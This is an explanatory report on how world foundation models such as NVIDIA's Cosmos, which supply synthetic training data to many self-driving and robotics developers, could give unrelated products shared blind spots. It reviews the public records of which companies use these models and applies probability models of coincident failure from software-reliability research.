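# Common-mode failures when many developers train on data from the same world foundation model

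## World foundation models, synthetic training data and common-mode failure

A world foundation model is a large neural network, trained mostly on video, that generates or predicts scenes of the physical world. Developers of self-driving cars and robots use these models to make training footage, because rare events take a long time to record on real roads and some are too dangerous to stage. The chip maker NVIDIA released the best-known family, Cosmos, in January 2025 under a licence that lets companies of any size use it commercially. One model can therefore supply training data to many companies, and a flaw in it can affect products that are otherwise unrelated.

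Suppose two companies independently build driving software. Both lack enough footage of rain at night and fill the gap with clips from the same world foundation model. That model always draws a cyclist in a rain cape as a dark, shapeless figure with no wheels. Each company trains its detector, the part of the software that finds road users in camera images, on these clips. On a wet night, a real cyclist in a cape rides past two cars, one running each company's software, and both detectors miss her. How plausible this hypothetical case is depends on how developers use generated clips to train detectors.

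### Inputs and outputs

*Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), the paper that introduced Cosmos, gives a formal definition. Write $x_{0:t}$ for the video up to time $t$, and $c_t$ for a "perturbation" of the world at that moment, which may be a robot's action, a sentence describing a change, or something random. The model $\mathcal{W}$ predicts the next observation:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = \mathcal{W}(x_{0:t}, c_t)$$

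Repeated prediction yields a video. The word "foundation" refers to training in two stages. NVIDIA trained the general model on about 100 million clips cut from 20 million hours of video. An adopter then trains it further on a much smaller set of recordings from its own cars or robots. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes the general model as a "shared prior" that transfers between tasks such as robotics and driving. Two independent adopters therefore start with the same general picture of how objects look and move, and their models differ only because each trains on its own recordings.

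Synthetic training data are examples generated by a program rather than recorded by a sensor. Graphics engines like those used in games have supplied them for years, but the scenes require much hand-building and look somewhat artificial. Here, a generator is a world foundation model used to produce synthetic data, and a downstream model is any perception, driving or robot-control model that learns partly from a generator's output. The paper that introduced Cosmos listed synthetic data among several possible uses but included no experiments on any of them; those followed within months.

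### Three routes to a training clip

Current Cosmos models make a video by starting with noise and removing it in steps until a clear clip remains. The developer steers the process by supplying material that stays fixed while the model generates the rest. *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a later generation of the family, describes the kinds of material a developer can supply.

A developer can generate a new scene from a written description, either alone or with one image that serves as the opening frame. To continue a clip, the developer supplies several opening frames and the model generates what happens next. The footage has no labels in either case, so a person or another model has to mark where the cars and pedestrians are before a detector can learn from it.

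Re-rendering avoids that work. The developer supplies a complete control video that shows the geometry of a scene but not its appearance, using outlines, distances or coloured regions. The video can come from a simulator or from recorded footage. NVIDIA's developer guide also lists laser scans, road maps and 3D boxes around objects as inputs to Cosmos Transfer, its re-rendering model. A text prompt sets the weather and the light. The objects should stand where the control video puts them, so the labels of the original scene carry over to the new one.

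### One clip, from prompt to detector

Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA used re-rendering for driving data in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*. They began with recorded drives already labeled with lane lines, crosswalks, traffic lights, and a 3D box around each vehicle or person. Each clip then went through five steps.

1. Software draws the labels alone, as lines and boxes, from the position of the car's front camera. This is the control video.
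2. A language model rewrites the caption of the original drive for new weather or a new time of day. In one example the caption describes a suburban street at night, lined with palm trees. The rainy version adds puddles and wet pavement and leaves the parked cars where they were.
3. The generator turns the control video and the new caption into a photorealistic clip of 121 frames, about four seconds. Another model can extend it to the car's other cameras.
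4. A vision-language model, which takes in video and answers in text, looks for objects that vanish, warped shapes and rendering glitches. It threw out 3% of the clips.
5. The remaining clips, with the labels of the original drive, join real clips in the detector's training set.

The team generated seven variants of each real clip, with conditions ranging from golden hour to fog, and then trained BEVFormer, a detector that works from camera images. With 2,000 real clips alone, it scored 0.299 on a scale from 0 to 1 that allows some error in distance. When half the clips in each training pass were generated, the score rose to 0.337 overall and from 0.280 to 0.323 in rain. A larger synthetic share did not always help. On a public dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, the score was 0.634 with a synthetic share of one third and 0.627 with a share of one half, barely above the 0.625 without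 any generated clips.

These scores measure only vehicle detection, so they would not show whether the same training had distorted the detector's representation of cyclists.

### Robot policies and inferred actions

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, so its training examples have to pair images with movements. Generated video has no movement data, so Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimated the movements in *DreamGen*. They first trained a video generator further on recordings of people steering a robot by remote control. From a starting image and a written instruction, the generator produced a video of the robot carrying out the task. They then ran an inverse dynamics model over the video to estimate the movements that led from one frame to another, and trained a policy on the pairs of images and estimated movements.

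The test used a humanoid robot whose real recordings showed only picking things up and putting them down. On 14 new behaviours, such as pouring water or opening a laptop, a policy trained on the real recordings succeeded 11.2% of the time, and part of that score was credit for just picking up the object. Policies trained on the generated videos reached 43.2%. These policies had no real examples of the new behaviours, so no real data could correct errors in the videos.

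In the driving case, the label exists before re-rendering produces the picture, but in *DreamGen* a model estimates the label from the generated picture. This difference matters for errors. By default, Jang and colleagues trained the label-estimating model on the same recordings as the generator.

### Independent failures, blind spots and common-mode failures

Suppose a house has two smoke alarms of different brands. A dead battery in one doesn't make a dead battery in the other more likely, so these failures are independent. But if both alarms have ionisation sensors, which respond quickly to open flames and slowly to smouldering ones, they share a blind spot, a kind of situation in which each fails far more often than its average performance suggests. Both will miss a fire smouldering in a sofa overnight. This is a common-mode failure, in which several systems fail in the same situation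 because of a shared cause. The second alarm still helps when the first has a dead battery, but it adds almost no protection against the smouldering fire, and the owner can't tell this from the brand names.

The term "common-mode failure" has a history in software. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), on code written by AI agents, takes its definition from the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, under which two products of the same interpretation fail on the same inputs. If an agent misreads a specification and then writes both the program and its tests, the program passes the tests despite the error. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* gives a physical example, a robot with a separate safety layer that checks each proposed action. If the robot's action model and the safety layer both depend on one camera view and a pallet blocks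 it, the check may confirm the model's mistake.

In both of those examples, the shared cause is inside one product, so its makers could find it. A world foundation model supplies training data for many products, so engineers at either company in the opening example could inspect every line of their own code without learning that the other company's detector has the same weakness.

Two detectors can also miss the same object for reasons unrelated to the generator. A cyclist in dark clothes on an unlit road in heavy rain is hard for any camera to pick out and rare in every developer's footage. Shared failures are evidence of a problem with the generator only to the extent that they occur more often than the difficulty of the scene would explain.

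### How a generator can create a shared blind spot

Omission occurs when the generator never produces a certain situation. Ren and colleagues write that generative models often perform poorly on accidents and extreme weather because real-world data contain so little of either. The choice of training video can make this worse. Driving made up 11% of the video used to train the first Cosmos models. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) reports that, for a later version, NVIDIA's filters for blemishes such as distortion, visual noise and overlaid text kept only about 4% of the clips. A filter for visual noise may be especially likely to remove footage of night-time rain, but this is a guess.

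Omission alone is the mildest of the three problems, because a company that adds generated clips to its real footage still has every real example of cyclists in rain capes. The harm comes when the company stops looking for more because it believes the generator has covered rain.

In a *wrong depiction*, the situation appears but looks wrong. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* compares an older re-rendering model with its successor on particular control videos. The older model drew a truck where the control video had a pedestrian near the pavement, put a car on the wrong side of the street facing the wrong way, and added a distorted black car that appeared in neither the prompt nor the control video. The newer model got these scenes right.

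NVIDIA also measured the problem by running detectors on generated versions of 1,000 labelled clips and checking the results against the human labels. For 3D boxes around objects, the older model's clips scored 0.243, the newer model's 0.394 and the real videos 0.476. For lane markings, the newer model's clips and the real videos both scored 0.637. So detectors now pick out the road layout about as well in generated clips as in real footage, but they still do worse on the things moving on it. Because the scores are averages over objects, a road user that the model always gets wrong could go unnoticed.

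Ren and colleagues generated their clips with the older model in this comparison. Their detector improved after training on data in which another detector found objects only about half as well as in real video. Flawed data can evidently help on average, so a higher average score is weak evidence that no blind spot has formed.

When re-rendering depicts an object wrongly, the object's existing label becomes wrong too. The box is still labeled "pedestrian", but the pixels inside it show a truck. The black car has no box, so a detector trained on the clip learns to treat such shapes as background. The automatic filter offers limited protection because its instructions concern the look of the video and don't mention labels, so a crisp, steady, realistic truck could pass.

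When footage has no labels, the model used to label it can introduce errors. Ren and colleagues built a labelling model that infers road maps and 3D boxes from ordinary dashcam video by further training a Cosmos model. The video and its labels can then contain errors that come from the same base model. In robotics, the written instruction is part of the label, so a video that shows a different action is mislabelled. When NVIDIA used a Cosmos model to generate robot videos of unfamiliar behaviours, two automated judges scored it 70.2 and 59.6 for following the instruction. Their best scores for unfamiliar objects were 91.8 and 69.4, respectively.

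Developers have begun to build checks for these problems. *Grounded-Dreamer* (2026) replays the inferred movements in a physics simulator and discards clips whose movements fail. *VeriTouch* (2026), whose generator produces touch signals as well as video, screens both before inferring any actions.

### The four conditions

For the two companies to miss the same cyclist because of the generator, four things must all hold.

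1. Several developers use the same generator, or data from it.
2. The generator's flaws reach the downstream models.
3. The flaws survive each company's own data and testing.
4. The resulting failures coincide.

A company can train on the generator's output without running it, since Ren and colleagues released 81,802 generated driving clips for anyone to download. Not every company that uses Cosmos trains on its output, however. The self-driving developer Waabi, one of the first adopters that NVIDIA named, was evaluating it for searching and curating recorded data.

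The second condition depends on how much of the training data is synthetic and which clips it includes. Random errors may average out in training, but a detector can learn an error that the generator repeats in every rainy clip.

The worry is most likely to fail on the third point, because companies also have real footage and drive on real roads. Generated data can even repair a blind spot. Ren and colleagues noticed that their driving policy had seen too few scenes with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. When they added generated clips of such scenes, amounting to at most 2% of the training set, the error of the predicted driving path in those scenes fell by about a tenth, while performance on general driving barely changed. Blind spots are harder to correct when a company has no real examples of the situation, as with the new behaviours in *DreamGen*. They are harder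 still to correct if the company tests its system inside the generator that produced its training data, a use that *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* proposes under the name of policy evaluation. Stanford Law School points out that a model trained on a simulation's simplifications may do well in testing but fail when it meets real conditions that the simulation left out.

The fourth condition does not follow from the other three. Both companies could inherit flaws from the generator and still fail in different places, because they wrote different prompts, mounted their cameras at different heights or chose different detectors. Failures can coincide without happening at the same time. If a car from one company and a car from the other miss the same kind of cyclist in different cities a month apart, their failures coincide for the purposes of this section, because a passenger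 who switched companies would have gained no protection against that failure.

Evidence on the four conditions comes from different sources. Company announcements, model documentation and research papers show who uses which generator, which is evidence on the first condition. Experiments that train a model on generated data and test it on real data provide evidence on the second, and also on the third if they mix real footage into the training data. Testing the fourth requires comparing at least two separately built systems case by case. Much of the work that does this compares other kinds of systems, such as programs that separate teams wrote to one specification or language models that answer the same questions, so applying its results to cars and robots is an inference. In recalls and outages, many vehicles fail in the same way, but they usually run one company's software, so the first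 three conditions hardly apply.

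## Which companies use the same world foundation models, according to public records

Flaws in a world foundation model can cause a common-mode failure only if several companies train on its data. NVIDIA publishes long lists of companies that use Cosmos, but a company can be listed for generating training footage, searching its old video, or intending to join an industry group. The lists include a few robot developers that generate training data with Cosmos, but no clear case of two driving developers that do.

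### Cosmos releases in 2025 and 2026

Cosmos began in January 2025 as a set of general video generators with supporting tools. On 18 March NVIDIA (2025) divided the family by task. Cosmos Predict continues a scene from text, images or video, Cosmos Transfer re-renders a scene from a control video, and Cosmos Reason interprets footage and can help label and sort it. NVIDIA updated all three within about a year. It claimed that the new Predict became up to ten times more accurate after developers trained it further on their own recordings, so the model a company runs may differ considerably from the public one.

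On 1 June NVIDIA (2026) launched Cosmos 3, which does the work of all three in one model. Its two main sizes are Nano, with 16 billion parameters (the numbers that a neural network adjusts in training), and Super, with 64 billion. A developer can now generate a clip and label it with the same trained parameters, so the picture and its label can share errors too.

A 4-billion-parameter version, Cosmos 3 Edge, followed on 15 July. It is small enough to run on a robot's own computer, and according to NVIDIA (2026), adapting it to a particular robot, vehicle or sensor takes about a day. Joshi (2026) announced more open models in early November in *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation*. A Turkish technology site counted four of them (*NVIDIA Cosmos 3 otonom testleri değiştiriyor*, 2026).

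The release most relevant to shared flaws is the Cosmos Data Factory, a package of ready-made workflows that NVIDIA (2026) presented on 18 November. A coding agent runs the workflows from two prompts, one to set up the software and one to start a job, such as generating driving scenarios. Other components select, vary and label the data. By NVIDIA's own measurement, driving scenarios cost 45 times less to generate this way than by traditional methods. Companies that accept the package's defaults lose some of the variety in prompts and filtering that would otherwise help prevent their systems from failing in the same ways.

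NVIDIA released Cosmos 3 under OpenMDW-1.1, a Linux Foundation licence for open models. *Cosmos 3* states that the licence covers the code, the weights, several synthetic datasets and a benchmark. Anyone can download the files, and cloud providers such as Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave host the model for customers who don't want to run it themselves. NVIDIA cannot see everything people do with downloaded weights, so its lists of users can be incomplete as well as promotional.

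NVIDIA's launch announcement for Cosmos 3 gives benchmark rankings but no download count. The closest figure to a user count is for a different family of models, Alpamayo, NVIDIA's open models for self-driving cars. NVIDIA said in March that more than 100,000 developers had downloaded them, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia wants to swap robotics' data problem for a compute problem* (2026). That total counts a student the same as a carmaker.

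The Cosmos Coalition launched with Cosmos 3, and its founding members are Agile Robots, Black Forest Labs, Generalist, LTX, Runway and Skild AI. The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei* describes it as an alliance whose members use NVIDIA's cloud for training and contribute models and data in return. In July NVIDIA named 22 Japanese organisations that "intend to join", including Sony, Honda's research arm and the self-driving developers TIER IV and Turing. Their intention to join is not evidence of what data they train on. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia launches Cosmos 3 Edge model* (2026) reports that, within this group, SoftBank is building a development platform on Cosmos, while Groove X uses NVIDIA's Jetson computers to power its companion robots, which requires no world model.

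### What the named adopters do with Cosmos

The companies on NVIDIA's January 2025 list were already involved with Cosmos in very different ways. Waabi's use was searching video, while Wayve, a British developer of driving software, was evaluating Cosmos for finding rare scenarios for safety testing. Uber contributed driving data. Of the four companies, only Foretellix, which sells tools to developers of self-driving vehicles, planned to generate training data.

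In March 2025, NVIDIA announced that 1X, Agility Robotics, Figure AI, Foretellix, Skild AI and Uber were adopting Cosmos "to generate richer training data". The announcement supports this claim for some of them. 1X was using Cosmos Predict and Transfer to train its humanoid robot NEO Gamma, and Skild AI was using Transfer to add variety to synthetic datasets. NVIDIA wrote that Agility "will be" an early adopter, and quoted its chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, on extending the company's photorealistic training data beyond what it could collect in the real world. No other adopter is quoted. Uber is mentioned again only in a paragraph about data curation, and NVIDIA doesn't explain in the announcement what Figure AI does with Cosmos.

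A year later, NVIDIA (2026) worded its claims more carefully, writing on 16 March that FieldAI and Skild AI were using Cosmos for data generation and that Generalist was using it to "explore" generating synthetic data. The Cosmos 3 launch announcement was vaguer again, describing Li Auto, Samsung, LG Electronics and others as "building on the Cosmos platform". The platform includes datasets and software tools as well as models, so a company could fit that description without generating any clips.

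| Use of Cosmos, as announced | Companies |
|---|---|
| Generates training data | 1X, Skild AI, FieldAI |
| Planned or was exploring this | Agility Robotics, Foretellix, Generalist |
| Uses, planned to use or was evaluating it for something else | Waabi and Wayve (searching video), Linker Vision (detecting traffic anomalies), Agile Robots (robot movements) |
| Named, but the use is vague or missing | Figure AI, Uber, Li Auto, Doosan Robotics, LG Electronics, Samsung, Nexar, Oxa |

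At least three robotics companies were generating training data with the same family of models. The robots involved may not face the same situations, since 1X makes a humanoid while Skild AI and FieldAI build general control software for many kinds of robot.

The evidence for cars is thinner. The closest cases are Nexar and Oxa, which NVIDIA wrote were both using Predict "to advance their autonomous driving systems". That could mean training on generated clips, but it could equally mean testing or predicting what other road users will do. NVIDIA did not disclose how Li Auto, a large carmaker, uses the platform. The opening example of the missed cyclist therefore remains hypothetical on the public record.

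Suppliers could make the overlap larger than the table suggests. Foretellix provides test scenarios and data tools to other developers. In March 2025 NVIDIA also named Parallel Domain, which was using a Cosmos workflow to vary the weather and lighting in its sensor simulations. A driving company that buys data from either might train on Cosmos output without appearing on any list of Cosmos users, and perhaps without knowing.

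NVIDIA also develops driving software. The Decoder reports that Uber plans to run a fleet on NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software in 28 cities by 2028, starting in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in 2027. Experiments by Ren and colleagues show that NVIDIA's researchers train driving models on Cosmos clips, but the experiments don't establish that DRIVE AV was trained on any.

Some of the best-known self-driving companies have their own generators. Wayve has published a series called GAIA since 2023. In February 2026, Waymo described one it had adapted from Genie 3, a general world model from its sister company Google DeepMind. Tesla's engineers have shown a learned simulator that uses footage from Tesla's cars. An error specific to GAIA would have no obvious path to Waymo, but it could reach several car brands, because carmakers buy driving software from outside suppliers, as Nissan does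 from Wayve.

### Clips, datasets, weights and teachers

Two companies that each sample their own clips from Cosmos get different clips, so a glitch that happens once, such as a wheel that melts into the road, appears in only one training set. The two sets share only the errors that the generator makes repeatedly.

Developers who download the same finished dataset also share its one-off errors. NVIDIA released several such datasets with Cosmos 3. The one for driving, SDG-DriveSim, holds 264,000 clips of about 20 seconds each, or about 1,467 hours. A language model turned written prompts into scene descriptions, and NVIDIA rendered the scenes with Omniverse, its graphics-based simulation platform, rather than with Cosmos. The process can vary weather, light and road surface almost endlessly, but it uses only nine maps, eight pedestrian figures and three variations of pedestrian animation.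 About a third of the clips show a vehicle cutting in, and 2.7% involve an emergency vehicle. None of the seven scenario categories is devoted to cyclists, although bicycles might be among the ten vehicle categories.

SDG-DriveSim has captions but no boxes around objects, so a developer can't train a detector on it directly. It is better suited to training another generator, and NVIDIA used it to train Cosmos 3. A company that samples clips from Cosmos 3 and a company that trains its own generator on SDG-DriveSim therefore both depend to some extent on the same eight pedestrian figures. The effect on Cosmos 3 is probably slight, because the model had already trained on 347.7 million video clips and NVIDIA added the simulated scenes to cover rare situations. The effect could be much larger for a developer with little other footage. NVIDIA's warehouse dataset is easier to use for detection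 because its 122,952 clips include boxes. Two makers of warehouse robots could train their detectors on identical frames of people walking near forklifts.

Developers can inherit the same error through a model's weights, even if they use no generated footage. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) introduced GR00T 2, an open model for controlling robots that NVIDIA built on Cosmos. A company that adopts it starts with NVIDIA's weights and adds demonstrations of its own tasks. Foxconn is applying GR00T 2 to server manufacturing, Siemens is evaluating it for industrial uses, and Nexuni is testing it on laundry. NVIDIA reports an average success rate of 71% across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95% after five. The better such results are, the less private data a company needs and the more its robots depend on the weights it shares with other companies. These success rates don't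 measure whether different companies' robots fail in the same situations.

Developers can also copy a model's behaviour. Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model with 32 billion parameters, is too large for a car's computer. NVIDIA intends it as a teacher for smaller models, which carmakers would train to imitate its decisions. This is called distillation. If the teacher brakes late for a shapeless figure in the rain, a small model trained on its responses will brake late too, even if the carmaker supplies its own footage of such a figure. The footage helps only if the carmaker also checks the teacher's responses against what a careful driver would do.

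The Decoder's account of the launch names no carmaker that had distilled a model this way, so distillation was an intended use at that point. The potential reach widened on 1 December, when NVIDIA announced Alpamayo 2 Edge, which extends the family from passenger cars to humanoid robots, mobile robots and vehicles for farming, construction, mining and logistics. NVIDIA also offers a simulation framework for training driving models and OmniDreams, which generates rare traffic scenes. A carmaker that used both along with the teacher model would depend on NVIDIA for its own model's driving behavior and for many of the situations meant to expose faults in that behavior.

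### Shared parts under different names

To avoid sharing its competitors' mistakes, a company might choose a generator that few of them use. A model's name is a poor guide to what it shares with other models, because developers routinely build new models from existing parts. The lineage of Cosmos 3, meaning the chain of models, components and datasets behind it, includes work by the Chinese company Alibaba.

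In Cosmos 3, an encoder compresses each video into a much smaller code, the generator learns to produce such codes, and a matching decoder turns them back into pictures. NVIDIA took the encoder from Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, one of Alibaba's open video generators, and did not change it during training. The original Cosmos platform had included NVIDIA's own compression models. In Cosmos 3, after compression and a further merging step, one unit of code covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels over four frames, so a distant pedestrian 60 pixels tall spans about two units from head to foot.

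A developer who generated clips with Wan2.2-TI2V-5B instead of Cosmos 3 would therefore still use the same encoder, and fine details that the encoder loses would be missing from both sets of clips. This overlap is narrow, because the encoder and decoder affect how sharply a pedestrian appears but not whether the scene contains one. No published comparison establishes that two generators with the same encoder make the same mistakes about road users.

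The starting weights may matter more. NVIDIA began training both the part of Nano and Super that interprets a prompt and the part that generates output from the weights of Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's open vision-language model. Two smaller Qwen3-VL models also wrote the captions for Cosmos 3's training images and videos. If the captioning model calls every cyclist in a cape a pedestrian, the generator has little chance to learn the difference from its captions. Later training on hundreds of millions of images and clips may well have overwritten much of what the original weights contained, and NVIDIA had trained the captioning models further for the job. But screening Cosmos clips with Qwen3-VL is still not an independent check, because the generator and the checker began as the same model.

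| Model or dataset | Parts and data it inherits |
|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano and Super | Encoder from Wan2.2; starting weights from Qwen3-VL; captions by retrained Qwen3-VL models |
| Cosmos 3 Edge | Encoder from Wan2.2; a language model that NVIDIA trained itself |
| Wan2.2-TI2V-5B | Source of the encoder in Cosmos 3 |
| Driving generator of Ren and colleagues | An earlier Cosmos model |
| GR00T 2 | Cosmos |
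| SDG-DriveSim | Omniverse scenes, with no Cosmos footage |

A maker can replace some of these parts. For Cosmos 3 Edge, NVIDIA trained the language model from scratch, although its design largely follows a small Qwen model. The Cosmos 3 family's technical report describes the same Wan encoder for every model size.

The generations of Cosmos are also linked through their training data. To teach Cosmos 3 to re-render scenes from road maps and boxes, NVIDIA used 1.1 million driving samples that it had collected for the work of Ren and colleagues. The training set also included simulated collisions that Transfer 2.5 had re-rendered, so output from one Cosmos model helped to train its successor. The collision clips yielded only about 3,400 of the 2.2 million examples in that stage of training, too few to make much difference by themselves. Nexar, which uses Cosmos, supplied more than 24,000 dashcam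 videos for the same stage.

The Coalition could make generators even less distinct from one another. Black Forest Labs, Runway and LTX all make their own image or video generators, and members contribute models and research while using NVIDIA's technology and training tools. NVIDIA's announcement doesn't show that any of the three has put a Cosmos component into its own products.

### What companies have not disclosed

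In these announcements, none of the companies NVIDIA named as generating training data with Cosmos said what share of its training data is synthetic. A robot developer could be taking 1% of its training examples from Cosmos or 90%. The companies also don't describe how they trained Cosmos further on their own recordings. If a company has added thousands of hours of rainy streets, its copy may no longer have the flaw that the public version has.

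Public records usually omit the model version as well. 1X and Skild AI were using Transfer in March 2025, before NVIDIA released the more accurate Transfer 2.5. They may since have regenerated or discarded their data, or they may have kept it, because replacing old training clips costs money and might barely change average scores. An outsider who knows only that a robot's maker "uses Cosmos" can't tell which version's errors to look for.

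A watermark could in principle make generated footage traceable. In March 2025, NVIDIA announced that it was working with Google DeepMind to add one, called SynthID, to clips from the Cosmos service hosted on NVIDIA's website. The announcement did not cover clips that companies generate on their own machines with the downloaded weights.

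## What probability theory says about failures with a shared cause

Even a complete record of which companies train on Cosmos would not show how often their systems fail together. Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical programs, such as those that control aircraft, more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and letting the correct versions outvote a faulty one. The gain in reliability depends on how often the versions fail together, and the mathematics the engineers developed to estimate this is a good starting point for driving and robot systems.

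### Hard situations make separate systems fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs written by teams that never communicate fail independently only under a condition that real problems are unlikely to meet.

Consider all the teams that could have built the system, and let $\theta(x)$ be the fraction whose system fails in a given situation $x$, such as a cyclist in a rain cape on a wet night. If we pick two teams at random, each team's system fails in $x$ with probability $\theta(x)$. For a given $x$, the two failures are independent, so both systems fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$.

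Nobody knows which situation a vehicle will meet next, so the last step is to average over all situations, counting each as often as it occurs. Writing $E$ for this average, one system fails with probability $E[\theta]$ and both fail with probability $E[\theta^2]$. The difference between $E[\theta^2]$ and $E[\theta]^2$ is the variance of $\theta$, a measure of how much difficulty differs between situations:

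$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

If the systems failed independently, the probability that both fail would be $E[\theta]^2$ alone. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every situation is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than 25%, because when one coin lands tails, the condition is more likely to be the one that favours tails.

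The gap is far larger when most situations are easy and a few are very hard. Suppose a hard situation arises once in 10,000 encounters, and half of all systems fail in it. In all other situations, a system fails once in 100,000 encounters. The averages over a million encounters are as follows:

| Situation | Encounters | One given system fails | Both systems fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 100 | 50 | 25 |
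| All others | 999,900 | 10 | 0.0001 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 60 | 25 |

Each system fails in about 60 of every million encounters, a probability of $6 \times 10^{-5}$. If the failures were independent, both would fail with probability $3.6 \times 10^{-9}$, less than once in 250 million encounters. The true probability is $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$, or once in 40,000, about 7,000 times higher. If one system has failed, the chance that the other fails too is 42%, even though the two teams shared no code or data.

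Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect of voting with illustrative figures, because no measurements existed. In their example, a single version failed twice in 10,000 runs, and no situation caused more than 10% of teams' versions to fail. A majority vote among five versions failed about a hundred times less often than one version, but assuming independent failures predicted an improvement of more than 100,000 times. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 versions, compared with five if failures were independent. In situations where more than half of all teams' versions fail, adding voters makes the result worse, because the majority is usually wrong. If most companies' detectors miss a cyclist in a cape, a vote among a hundred of them will also miss her.

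The derivation doesn't require people to write the systems by hand, so for trained detectors the "teams" can be companies that differ in their prompts, recordings, camera positions and choice of model. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) notes that researchers had already extended the model to systems without software. It also stresses that the model describes averages over all the pairs that could have been built, and that a particular pair may do much better or worse. For example, two systems whose weaknesses lie in entirely different situations never fail together. Estimating $\theta(x)$ directly would require testing many separately built systems in situation $x$, and such a collection rarely exists outside experiments.

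### How much a shared generator adds

For two finished systems, nobody needs to know $\theta$. Littlewood and colleagues show that the chance of a joint failure is the product of the two separate failure rates plus a covariance, a number that is positive when the systems tend to fail in the same cases:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ fail}) = P_A P_B + \mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

The covariance is how much more often the systems fail together than they would if their failures were independent. Anyone who can run both systems on the same representative cases can estimate it by counting their separate and joint failures. This can be hard when joint failures are rare. In the example above, a tester would see about one joint failure in 40,000 encounters.

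To see how much of the excess a shared generator could cause, the model needs another source of chance, which is the generator each company happens to use. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, supply the algebra for a related case, several models that developers train further from one shared set of pretrained weights. Let $q_g(x)$ be the chance that a system trained with generator $g$ fails in situation $x$. If $\theta(x)$ is now the average of $q_g(x)$ over all generators, two companies that use the same one fail together with probability

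$$E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}_g(q_g(x))\big]$$

The last term measures how much the choice of generator changes the chance of failure in a given situation. It is zero for companies that choose their generators independently.

How much a shared generator raises joint failure depends on the kind of flaw. Suppose half of all generators draw the caped cyclist well and half draw her badly, so that a detector misses her 10% of the time after training on data from a good one and 90% of the time after training on data from a bad one. The average miss rate is still 50%. The chance that two companies' detectors both miss her is 25% if they trained on data from different generators and 41% if they trained on data from the same one. Sharing a generator therefore raises joint failure by about two thirds, on top of the 7,000-fold increase from the difficulty of the situation.

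Now suppose one generator in a hundred has a flaw that makes every detector trained with it miss the cyclist, while detectors trained with any of the other 99 always find her. Two companies with different generators both miss her once in 10,000 cases, and two with the same generator once in a hundred, so sharing makes joint failure a hundred times as likely. A shared generator therefore increases joint failure by the largest factor in situations that would otherwise be easy, which are also the ones a safety team has the least reason to examine.

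Both examples assume that the flaw passes fully into the detectors and that a company's own footage does nothing to correct it. Real footage of cyclists in capes would make $q_g(x)$ more similar across generators and shrink the last term.

### Development methods that differ on purpose

If similar methods lead teams into the same mistakes, a project can require different ones. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the Eckhardt–Lee model to teams that work under different constraints, such as different programming languages or test methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, $\theta_A$ or $\theta_B$, and the chance that both systems fail becomes

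$$E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, so systems from two companies that train on different data can fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Suppose company A trains on Cosmos clips and half of its possible systems fail on caped cyclists, while company B trains on scenes from a graphics engine and half of its possible systems fail in low sun. Each situation arises once in 10,000 encounters, and everywhere else each system fails once in 100,000, as before. Each company still has about 60 failures per million encounters. But their systems fail together only about 0.0011 times per million, compared with 0.0036 if their failures were independent.

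Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming such a favourable pattern in a real application. They conclude more modestly that versions built by two different methods will usually have fewer failures in common than two versions built by the same method. Littlewood and Miller proved that if a system works as long as any one of its five versions works, and three equally good methods are available, splitting the versions 2–2–1 among the methods is better than splitting them 3–1–1.

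The result depends on the methods being equally good. If one method produces much worse systems, a pair built with two very different methods can be less reliable than two systems built with the better method. Diversity can even reduce reliability when three versions vote and two must be right. A company that chooses a less popular generator to avoid its competitors' mistakes faces the same trade-off, and to judge it, the company has to know each generator's weaknesses as well as its average quality.

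### Ten companies and one flaw

For a person who meets one vehicle at a time, joint failure matters less than it might seem. Suppose ten companies each have a 10% chance of carrying a certain flaw. Their chances may be independent, or all ten may train on the same generator, so that either all of them inherit the flaw or none does. In both cases, the chance that a given vehicle has the flaw is 10%.

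| | Independent flaws | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of companies affected | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of that number | 0.9 | 9 |
| Chance that no company is affected | 35% | 90% |
| Chance that all ten are affected | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |

With a shared cause, failures happen on fewer occasions but affect more companies at once. The expected number is the same because averages add whether or not the events are related. A passenger who picks a company at random has a 10% chance of riding in a flawed car in both cases. If each flawed fleet causes the same number of crashes, and each crash involves only one car's mistake, the expected number of crashes is the same too.

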